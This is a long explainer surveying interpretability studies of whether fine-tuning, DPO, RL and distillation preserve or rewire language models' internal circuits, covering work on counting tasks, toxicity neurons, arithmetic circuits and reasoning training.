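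The lower half of the table shows that fine-tuning does not always preserve what a model already does well. These models could count b's almost perfectly from the start, and counting already fitted the fine-tuning data. They kept counting almost perfectly when the data included some counterexamples to the pattern. But when every string followed the pattern, accuracy on strings without it fell to 90% after 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁵ and to 20% after 10,000. The models drifted away from counting, apparently towards the shortcut.

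### When the learning rate is high

Jain and colleagues limit their claim to learning rates well below the pretraining rate, typically 10 to 1,000 times lower. Higher rates damaged some of the compiled models. After fine-tuning at 0.1, ten times the rate that produced the shortcut above, further training at a low rate did not restore the old way of counting. The grammar-trained models were more resilient, and relearned to count a's with small updates even after fine-tuning at their highest rate, 10⁻⁴. But if counting b's had been rare in pretraining, pruning the models fine-tuned at this rate revealed a wrapper only when the fine-tuning data contained the pattern.

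In another compiled model, whether fine-tuning preserved the old algorithm depended on the learning rate. The model finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first layer and reading off the fifth one in its third layer. Fine-tuning trained it to return a letter of a different rank, which only requires reading from another place in the sorted list. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the model kept the sorting step, changed the reading step, and got 91% right. At 0.001, training disrupted the sorting and accuracy was only 29%. At 0.1, accuracy was 99% although the old sorting step was gone, so the model must have found another way to do the task, and its high accuracy alone couldn't show whether the old algorithm had survived.

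### Stories without twists

To test the idea on more realistic language models, Jain and colleagues pretrained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by OpenAI models. Each story comes with instructions, which may ask for features such as dialogue or a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them again on stories with twists. As a control, they used a model pretrained only on stories without twists.

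Leaving twists out of the fine-tuning data didn't suppress them very well. When asked for a twist, the models still included one in 44% or 69% of their stories, depending on the learning rate. Adding training stories that lacked a twist even though the instructions asked for one brought the share down to 12%, the same as in the control.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
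| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Twists absent from pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models relearned twists faster than the control, although the control caught up by 3,000 steps. The measured twist rates are noisy. The rate for a model fine-tuned with a third method fell from 88% after 30 steps to 50% after 300, and the twist classifier was wrong about 8% of the time. The suppressed models' training loss is better evidence, and it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes also detected twists in the suppressed models' activations nearly as well as before fine-tuning, and much better than in the control.

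### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a similar kind of suppression with DPO, in a model that Jain and colleagues hadn't designed for the purpose. They used GPT-2 medium, a raw pretrained model, and looked at individual neurons in its MLP layers. An MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

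Here x is the residual stream and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each neuron's activity, mᵢ, depends on how x compares with its key vector kᵢ. The neuron then adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the stream. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe in direction. Many of these vectors raise the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score of the model's replies to provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

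DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208. But the toxic vectors hardly changed. Every weight matrix and vector in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons were less active because DPO had slightly altered many neurons in earlier layers, which together moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys.

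In Jain and colleagues' counting task, the old computation still runs and the wrapper changes its result. In GPT-2 medium, the learned change acts before the old neurons and makes them less likely to activate. It is also spread across many layers, whereas the counting wrappers were often confined to a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads the change because it penalises outputs that differ too much from the original model's, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. They didn't test this, and the two studies also differ in their tasks and models.

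Later work supports the finding that the toxic vectors remain but revises the explanation of how DPO gets around them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger pretrained models. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, was one of the researchers. They took the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model and set their activity to its average level after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it. In GPT-2 medium, the toxicity score (from a different classifier than before) went from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO brought it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore accounted for

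(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 24%

of the effect. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

The rest seems to come from tiny changes in many neurons. In each model, 52% to 58% of MLP neurons pushed the output less in the toxic direction after DPO, and the others pushed it more. Of the neurons that pushed less, some promote toxic content and became less active, while others counter it and became more active. When Yang and colleagues set all the neurons in this group to their post-DPO activity, toxicity fell to 0.278 in Llama, close to DPO's 0.241, and to 0.138 in Mistral, below DPO's 0.191.

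That test is tilted toward a positive result because it includes every neuron that moved the right way and leaves out those that moved the wrong way. The copied activity levels may also reflect changes DPO made in the attention heads, so the test doesn't show that the change began in the MLP layers. But it does show that a few toxic neurons are far from enough to explain the effect, particularly in the larger models.

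On either account, DPO leaves the model with most of what it needs to write toxic text. Lee and colleagues returned GPT-2 medium to its original level of toxicity after DPO, and behaviour that fine-tuning has suppressed can come back after further training. A low toxicity score after DPO is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave after it is trained on something else.

### Keeping a bad cue

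Fine-tuning can also leave in place a bad way of getting right answers. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied this in image classifiers that were not transformers. They added a small box to each training picture and made its position depend on what the picture showed, so a model could get the answer from the box and ignore the object. Models trained this way did much worse when the researchers moved the boxes at random, while models trained without boxes were unaffected.

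Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. Two such models need not run the same algorithm, since they could rely on the same input feature but process it differently. The definition is closely related to robustness because it concerns which changes to the input a model can tolerate.

They connected this to the geometry of training. Given two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, one can test every mixture

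θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

as t goes from 0 to 1. If the loss rises above a straight line between the two models' own losses, there is a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues argue that models with a barrier between them must rely on different features, after allowing for the fact that neurons can swap places without changing what a network computes. Their box-reading and object-reading models did have such a barrier. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, often ends at a point with no barrier between it and the pretrained model. A model that learned to read the box in pretraining may therefore go on reading it, even after fine-tuning on pictures without the misleading boxes.

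The word "may" matters because, even if a barrier means that two models differ, two models without one aren't necessarily alike. The geometry makes it plausible that the fine-tuned model still relies on the bad cue, but testing this requires moving the boxes and seeing how the model responds.

So evidence that fine-tuning preserves mechanisms isn't evidence that it makes models more robust. A preserved mechanism is only as robust as the feature it relies on. The counting model kept its old mechanism and scored 98.3% on strings that resembled its training data, but it failed almost completely when the relation between a's and b's changed. To make classifiers less dependent on the box, Lubana and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that pushes the model across the barrier. By getting the model to abandon its old mechanism, the method reduced reliance on misleading cues more than other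 recent methods did on their synthetic datasets.

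## Circuits that are rewired when the base model fails at the task

Llama-7B could already find the right object in most of the box prompts, and GPT-2 small almost always favoured the right name. Fine-tuning may have kept these models' mechanisms only because they already worked. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* makes this objection. People usually fine-tune a model because it does badly at something, and such a model may have no mechanism worth strengthening.

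To test this, they wrote five kinds of maths problem that Pythia-1.4B, a raw pretrained model, mostly gets wrong, and trained it on each kind with LoRA. The table shows its accuracy on problems that were not in the training data.

| Task | Example | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 12 + 7 = | 47% | 97% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | the same with larger numbers | 10% | 70% |
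| Multiplication and division | 26 * 15 = | 40% | 96% |
| Continuing a sequence | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 16% | 93% |
| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 19% | 93% |
| Evaluating a function | y = 5x + 201 for x = 4 | 32% | 99% |

Pythia did poorly on these tasks, but it got 40% of multiplications and divisions right before fine-tuning. Guessing would almost never give the right number, so the model must already have computed or remembered something useful. The study therefore doesn't cover tasks that a model can't do at all.

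### How an edge gets into the circuit

Prakash and colleagues compared heads. Wang and colleagues also compared edges, and estimated the effect of each with a version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The score of an edge E is

score(E) = | (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ) |

Here e_clean is the activation that passes along the edge on the original prompt, and e_corr is the activation on a corrupted prompt, such as one with a minus sign in place of the plus. L is the loss, which measures the error in the model's output. The gradient ∇L(eₖ) measures how sharply the loss changes when the activation moves slightly away from eₖ. The points e₁ to eₘ lie along the path from the clean activation to the corrupted one, and the researchers used m = 5.

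Suppose the activation is a single number that is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradients at the five points are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.3, so the edge's score is (5 − 2) × 0.3 = 0.9. A method that used only the first gradient would score the edge 0 and miss it.

The formula takes the absolute value of the scores, so an edge that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can rank as high as one that pushes it towards the right answer.

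Wang and colleagues kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores and repeated the search at ten checkpoints during training. On most tasks, the circuits had a faithfulness above 80% before and during training. The main exception was addition and subtraction, where faithfulness was 77.52% before training.

### Same nodes, different edges

For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, the researchers counted how many nodes and edges had been added to or removed from the circuit. They averaged these counts and divided them by the size of the first circuit. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edges added or removed were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

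A circuit's nodes can stay the same while its edges change. Suppose a circuit consists of four components, A, B, C and D, and the output.

- Before training, its edges are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→output.
- After training, they are A→B, A→D, B→C, C→D and D→output.

Both circuits contain the same five nodes, so the node overlap is 5/5 = 1. They share three of the seven edges that appear in either circuit, so the edge overlap is 3/7 = 0.43. Component C used to get its input from A and now gets it from B. Whether this changes the algorithm depends on whether B sends C the same information that A did.

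Edges change more than nodes partly because a node counts as part of the circuit as long as it keeps one edge. If every node has four edges and training replaces a tenth of all edges at random, the chance that a given node loses all four is about 1 in 10,000. Even random changes would therefore alter a circuit's edges much more than its nodes.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained all of the model's weights, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. OPT, the largest of the three, had the highest rates of change.

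### What a new edge could mean

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises edges to form a new circuit. For several reasons, this may not mean that the model has learned a new algorithm.

In a transformer, every component can read what earlier components have added to the residual stream, so nearly all the connections exist before fine-tuning. A "new" edge is one whose score has risen into the top 5%. Because the share is fixed, each edge that enters the circuit pushes another out. If the lowest-scoring edge in the circuit has a score of 4.1 and the highest-scoring edge outside it has 4.0, a slight increase in the outside edge's score would swap them.

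An edge's score also depends on more than the two components it connects. It can rise because the sender's signal differs more between the two prompts, because the receiver responds more strongly, or because some later component has more influence on the output. If fine-tuning strengthened one late head, edges that feed that head could score higher even if the information they carry stayed the same.

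Unlike Prakash and colleagues in their study of the boxes task, Wang and colleagues didn't test what any component does before or after training. In a summary for general readers, they write that most of the key pieces stay intact while the strength and pattern of their connections change. That description fits strengthening about as well as rewiring.

It is also unclear what the circuits found before fine-tuning compute. A faithful circuit reproduces the full model's mistakes, and Pythia was wrong on 90% of sums up to 500, so its circuit mostly reproduces wrong answers. The model might have been attempting the sum and making errors, or it might have been producing a plausible number near one of the inputs. Comparing the circuits from before and after fine-tuning shows how an adding mechanism changed only if the model was already trying to add. If it was guessing, the comparison is between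 a guessing mechanism and an adding mechanism. The researchers could have separated these cases by looking for circuits only on problems that the model solved both before and after fine-tuning.

Another of their experiments suggests some reuse. They gave Pythia two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. It solved 0.9% of them before fine-tuning and up to 67% afterwards. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division, and compared the result with the circuit for two-step problems. The merged circuit and the two-step circuit shared 69 of their top 100 edges. However, the two single-step circuits shared 51 of their own top 100, so many of the 69 may handle numbers or the answer format in general.

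### Shrinking a circuit without changing the answers

Training can change a circuit a great deal while the model's behaviour stays nearly the same. Senthil Kumar (2026) set out to do this in *Circuit Condensation*. The method ranks the edges in a circuit, cuts the weakest, and trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. It repeats these steps, keeping a cut only if accuracy stays within five percentage points and the model still predicts ordinary text about as well as before.

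Senthil Kumar tried this on four simple behaviours in eight models, most of them instruction-tuned. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without changing the weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from training. The small circuits chose the same answer as the original models on a median of 96.5% of test prompts.

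On the name task in GPT-2 small, an ordinary search found a circuit with 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 in the published circuit. After condensation, the circuit had 24 heads, and 17 of them came from the published one, including all three main Name Movers. When Senthil Kumar swapped the signal that the S-Inhibition Heads carry about which name to ignore, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of prompt pairs after condensation, compared with 65% in the unmodified model. That step of the algorithm evidently survived and became easier to control through a small set of edges.

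So a large drop in the number of edges doesn't imply a new algorithm. The result is less informative about added edges, because nearly all the edges in the condensed circuits were already in the original models' circuits, whereas Wang and colleagues found both added and removed edges.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also shrank the circuits in Senthil Kumar's experiments to about half their original size, but the circuit in the boxes study grew. Circuit size after fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on the task and the search method, so size alone is weak evidence of whether a model learned something new.

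### The case for rewiring

Defenders of the rewiring view can reply that the edge changes are unlikely to be noise. Wang and colleagues tested this by altering between 10% and 90% of the data, for example changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15 or 12 + 7 to 12 − 7. They then searched for the circuit again and measured how many edges it shared with the first one. This tests the circuit's stability, which they call robustness. The pretrained model's circuits were much more stable than those in a model with random weights, even though the pretrained model got most of the problems wrong.

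A model with random weights is a weak baseline, since any model that responds consistently to arithmetic prompts would probably beat it. A better baseline for the changes from training would be how much the results vary when the search is repeated on one model.

The circuits changed less and less from one checkpoint to the next, which is better evidence against noise. If the edge changes came only from an unreliable search, they should have continued at about the same rate. Their decline suggests that learning caused them, although strengthened signals would also stabilize as learning slows.

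The researchers also used the edge changes to improve training. They found the five layers where edges had changed most, then trained a fresh copy of Pythia with larger LoRA matrices in those layers. On the sequence task, it reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose the five layers at random. With larger matrices in every layer, the scores were 94.6% and 92.1%. The edge changes therefore seem to indicate where the model most needs to adapt. But the chosen layers also had their own learning rate, and the paper doesn't say whether the random layers did too.

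The best argument for rewiring is that a model can keep the same nodes and still change its algorithm. In the earlier addition example, a model that starts using a carry signal it had ignored keeps every node but runs a new algorithm. Pythia's gains of 50 to 77 percentage points make such a change plausible, but only tests of what information passes along the edges could confirm it.

### Whether the old circuit shows where to train

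Some fine-tuning methods find the components that matter for a task and train only those. This relies on the assumption that the components that matter before training will still matter afterwards. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained the models on one task at a time while also training them to keep their ability to answer science questions.

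Their measure of change avoids the problem with cut-offs. They estimate the effect I of every edge on the output before and after training, and add up the differences:

distance = Σ | I_after(E) − I_before(E) |

An edge that moves slightly across a threshold now changes the distance only slightly. But the distance still can't distinguish strengthening from rewiring, because it grows both when an edge's effect doubles and when a previously unimportant edge becomes important.

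The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. Stability is the rank correlation between the edges in circuits the researchers found using two samples of the same data, so 1 would mean both samples give the edges the same ranking.

| Accuracy before training | Change in accuracy (points) | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 40% (logic, arithmetic, grammar) | +30 to +39 | 1.35–1.89 | 0.67–1.11 | 0.45–0.53 |
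| Above 70% (pronouns, sentiment, Winogrande) | +3 to +23 | 0.89–1.12 | 0.59–0.95 | 0.68–0.85 |
| 100% (only questions it already got right) | −3 to −7 | 0.80–1.06 | 0.74–0.89 | 0.80–0.85 |

The last row uses the same three tasks as the second. Winogrande is a test of working out what a sentence refers to.

As Wang and colleagues' objection predicts, attention circuits changed most on tasks the model initially did badly. Those circuits were also the least stable, so part of the larger measured change may come from noise in the circuit search.

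The last row covers questions that Mistral already answered correctly. The model had no room to improve, and its accuracy fell slightly, yet its attention circuits moved on average about 60% as far as on the tasks where it improved most. Much of the movement must therefore have causes other than learning to do the task. The model was also training on science questions, but in a separate test on a text-copying task, adding a second task made little difference to the attention distance (1.45 with it and 1.43 without).

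Chen and colleagues then identified 800 important components before training and froze the rest. On arithmetic, this worked better than training every weight, but no better than training 800 random components. Choosing components from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model worked substantially better. They conclude that a circuit found before training is out of date by the time training ends.

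That conclusion was too strong for arithmetic. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, three of the same researchers, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), tried several ways of choosing which fifth of Mistral-7B's weights to train. They got the following results on arithmetic with numbers of two to five digits.

| How they chose the weights | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 44% |
| Importance before training | 56% |
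| Importance after a brief trial run | 87% |
| Predicted importance after full training | 99% |

Choosing weights by their importance before training worked better than choosing at random here, except on the logic task, where it scored 87% and random choice scored 88%. The predictions were extrapolated from how each weight's importance changed during a trial run that used only 1% of the training data and 1% of the normal learning rate. On problems with more digits or steps, weights chosen by their importance before training or after the trial run did much worse, while those chosen by the predictions held up.

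These experiments test which weights to train, and these may differ from the weights that carry out the task. One component may already work well and need no training, while the error comes from another that has little influence yet. In the carrying example, the best place to train might be the connection that the model doesn't use. The results suggest that training often changes parts of the model outside an existing circuit, but they don't show that the circuit's own components stopped performing their original functions.

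### When the training objective changes

Fine-tuning usually leaves a language model predicting each token from the ones before it. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that developers had converted to masked diffusion. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and it writes by filling in blanks over several passes. Information can therefore travel from later words to earlier ones, along paths that an ordinary (autoregressive) language model doesn't have.

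The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B with diffusion models built from them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA respectively. In two of the four tasks, the name task and the task of completing a year with a later one, the earlier text is enough to find the answer. The other two require the model to take the whole text into account. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 2, 5 and 7, for instance, it could write (5 + 7) × 2, but whether 5 is a good first number depends on what comes later. In semantic infilling, the model has to supply a missing phrase that fits the text before and after it.

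For each task, they used 500 prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly, which avoids having to interpret a circuit that gives wrong answers. They then compared the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model. The last column gives the average layer of the components in those edges, weighted by the edges' scores.

| Task | Original model | Accuracy, before → after | Edge overlap | Average layer, before → after |
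| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Qwen | 96% → 90% | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Names | Llama | 97% → 88% | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen | 96% → 92% | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Later year | Llama | 94% → 83% | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen | 24% → 48% | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | Llama | 25% → 32% | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen | 63% → 75% | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
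| Infilling | Llama | 64% → 70% | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means about 320 of the 1,000 edges appear in both models. For Countdown in Qwen and Dream, only about 16 do.

The change in depth separates the two kinds of task more clearly than the overlap does. On the name task, the important components stayed in the middle and late layers, while on Countdown and infilling they moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs. This difference held across resampled prompts and in circuits with as few as 50 edges. The overlap doesn't separate the tasks very well, because infilling kept more of its edges than the name task did in the Qwen pair, and every task kept few in the Llama pair.

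The edges that survived on the name task seem to matter. Ablating these edges, which Qwen and Dream share, reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, ablating the early-layer structures reduced accuracy much more than ablating random or late-layer ones, so the move to earlier layers reflects a real change in which parts of the model perform the task.

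Even the preserved circuit didn't work exactly the same way. On the name task, a few components in Qwen strongly promote particular names, while in Dream this function is spread over more components. Dream may still run the same algorithm, divided differently among its components, but the researchers didn't test the role of each step.

Countdown is the strongest case for rewiring so far, because almost all the important edges changed, they moved to other layers, and the model got better at the task. It is harder to tell what caused the rewiring. The tasks with the largest shifts in depth were also those the original models did worst on, although the circuits came only from prompts they got right. Kong and colleagues also point out that the objective, the training data and the way the model produces text all changed at the same time. Training Qwen on Dream's data with its usual next-token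 objective would help separate these causes.

### When circuits change most

Low starting accuracy and a new training objective are both associated with larger changes to circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* also found a larger change when training imposed competing demands. The attention distance was 1.85 when Mistral-7B was trained to copy repeated text while keeping its performance on ten other tasks, and 1.43 when it was trained on copying alone.

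The evidence that longer training causes more rewiring is weaker. Increasing the training data for the name task from 500 to 100,000 examples only reduced the attention distance from 1.57 to 1.50. In a copying experiment, the circuit's distance from its starting point was 1.25 after one pass through the data, peaked at 1.65 after three, and was 1.35 after ten. Pythia's circuits also changed most at the start of training.

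Longer training may matter more when the data consistently favors a different procedure, as with the small models that gradually switched from counting to a shortcut.

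## Whether reasoning training builds new procedures

Most of the tasks so far need only a word or a number as an answer. Reasoning training teaches a model to solve long problems by writing out its working first. If fine-tuning ever builds new procedures, it should do so here, because the gains can be very large. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 32% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and a version of it trained for reasoning scored 94%.

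A model that writes out its reasoning also runs part of its algorithm in the text, where it records some intermediate results and reads them back before writing the next step. A model that can already add and multiply might learn to write down a sum and then multiply it. That would be a new procedure, even though its attention heads and MLP layers did only what they did before. Anyone can read the written steps, although the model may not use all of them. Studying the steps inside the network takes patching or similar tests, but most research on reasoning training only measures which problems a model solves.

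Developers train models to reason either with RL on automatically checked answers or by distillation, which uses SFT to train the model to reproduce a stronger model's written reasoning.

### Solving a problem once in many tries

A model's working varies from one sample to the next, so a model that usually fails at a problem may sometimes solve it. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is right with probability p, then

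pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions that other researchers had trained with RL on maths. The RL models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 samples per problem. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding and in maths problems with pictures, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

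For example, suppose a test has just two problems, and RL makes the model much better at problem A but unable to solve problem B.

| | p on A | p on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 92% |
| After RL | 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 50% |

In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem the RL model solved. They conclude that RL makes a model produce its existing solutions more often and doesn't teach it new ones.

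They also used perplexity to check whether the base model would be likely to write the RL model's solutions. Perplexity is low when a model gives the tokens in a text a high probability on average. Under the base model, the RL model's solutions had low perplexity compared with the base model's own solutions. But this test covered only two problems, and an average can hide a decisive step that the base model would be very unlikely to write. If the base model gave a single token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would rise by only about 1.4%.

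The pass@k results are consistent with RL strengthening existing procedures, but they measure only behaviour, and the base model may reach its rare correct answers in a different way from the RL model. Distillation gave a different result from RL. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every number of samples tested.

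### Lucky guesses and short training

With enough tries, a model can reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

To check whether models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the working for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, the base model had 25 such problems and gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The RL model gave sound solutions to 23 of its 25. On AIME24, the hardest test, the base model gave sound solutions to five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL model to four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the main result, though six problems is a small sample. Guessing is also much less of a worry in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

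Another objection is that the RL models hadn't trained for long enough. Yue and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each training problem instead of 8, which raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook it. RL models also write less varied solutions, which hurts them at large k. Making their sampling more random helped a little but didn't close the gap. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL training would close it.

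### Puzzles that the starting model never solves

If p is 0, no number of samples helps, and RL has no correct solutions to make more frequent. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks like this in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They cite earlier work in which ProRL, a method of prolonged RL training, extended what models could do on letter puzzles that the base model was bad at. Their own experiment uses puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program that accepts tapes containing a given sequence of colours.

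Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate is probably below 1 in 4,000.

Ordinary RL failed too. GRPO, the method Sun and colleagues used, compares the rewards for several answers to the same prompt, so if every answer earns zero, there is nothing to reinforce. They therefore first rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, but progress soon stalled, with almost no complete solutions. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly. The final model solved all the test puzzles.

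This is strong behavioural evidence that RL can take a model beyond what it could realistically sample before. But Sun and colleagues say that RL mainly sharpens existing skills when tasks are easier or the training set-up is weaker. The model also had some relevant ability before RL, because partial credit could only help if some of its programs already passed some test cases.

The abrupt rise could come from steady strengthening of old skills rather than the sudden appearance of a new mechanism. Suppose a program has 20 parts, all of which must be right. If the model gets each part right 70% of the time, it writes a correct program 0.08% of the time. At 95% per part, that rises to 36%, and at 99%, to 82%. The puzzles in this family also share a structure, so the model may have learned one template for all of them. The template would be a new procedure if the starting model had no version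 of it, but the scores can't show whether it had one.

Sun and colleagues also trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models did fairly well on harder versions and on combinations of features they had practised separately, but badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### A signal that only the reasoning model acts on

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution and try something else, typically after writing "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled version of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B.

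They took 300 samples of the reasoning model's written reasoning, had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked, and ran the same text through both models. In each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking and subtracted an overall average. The resulting directions, one for each model, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as often as adding its own direction did. Random noise and other control vectors had a smaller effect. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. The direction doesn't directly raise the logit of "wait", so Ward and colleagues suspect it represents something more abstract.

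This is like the model that computes a carry signal but doesn't use it. The base model already had the representation that the reasoning model uses to determine when to change course. The connection between that representation and this behavior seems to be new, so the algorithm has changed, even though Ward and colleagues present the result mainly as reuse.

The evidence covers one pair of models and only part of the mechanism, since the reasoning model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent and often doesn't when it is present. The experiments measured how often the model backtracked, not how many more problems it solved, so they don't show how much of the reasoning model's gain comes from the existing direction.

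### How much steering can recover

Venhoff and colleagues did measure the gain. They tried to make base models reason by adding vectors to their activations, without changing any weights. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were pretrained Qwen2.5 models trained with RL (the Open-Reasoner-Zero, or ORZ, series), four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the last, QwQ-32B, had both SFT and RL.

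The method works as follows.

1. Train a very small SAE on the reasoning model's average activations over each sentence. It sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step.
2. For each category, train a vector that makes the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's when added to the base model's activations.
3. Let the base model write a solution while the reasoning model reads along. Where they disagree about the next token, use the reasoning model's activations to choose a category, and add that category's vector to the base model. A small extra network sets the strength.

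The share recovered is the steered model's gain over the base model, divided by the reasoning model's gain. For ORZ-32B on MATH500, it is (81.8 − 61.1) / (95.8 − 61.1) = 60%. The last column averages the share over MATH500 and two other maths tests.

| Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Recovered, MATH500 | Recovered, three tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
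| ORZ-0.5B (RL) | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B (RL) | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 81% |
| ORZ-7B (RL) | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 62% |
| ORZ-32B (RL) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 68% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | −2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 20% |
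| QwQ-32B (SFT and RL) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 20% |

The RL pairs average about 76%. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for SFT, which matches their results only if QwQ-32B counts as an SFT model. The four distilled pairs alone average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new kinds.

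The reasoning model helped the steered model a lot. It determined where to steer and which category to use, and its outputs were the training target for the vectors. The controls suggest that this help doesn't explain all of the gain. In two RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain on two tests. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. In the RL pairs, the method steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, so the base model wrote most of each solution unaided.

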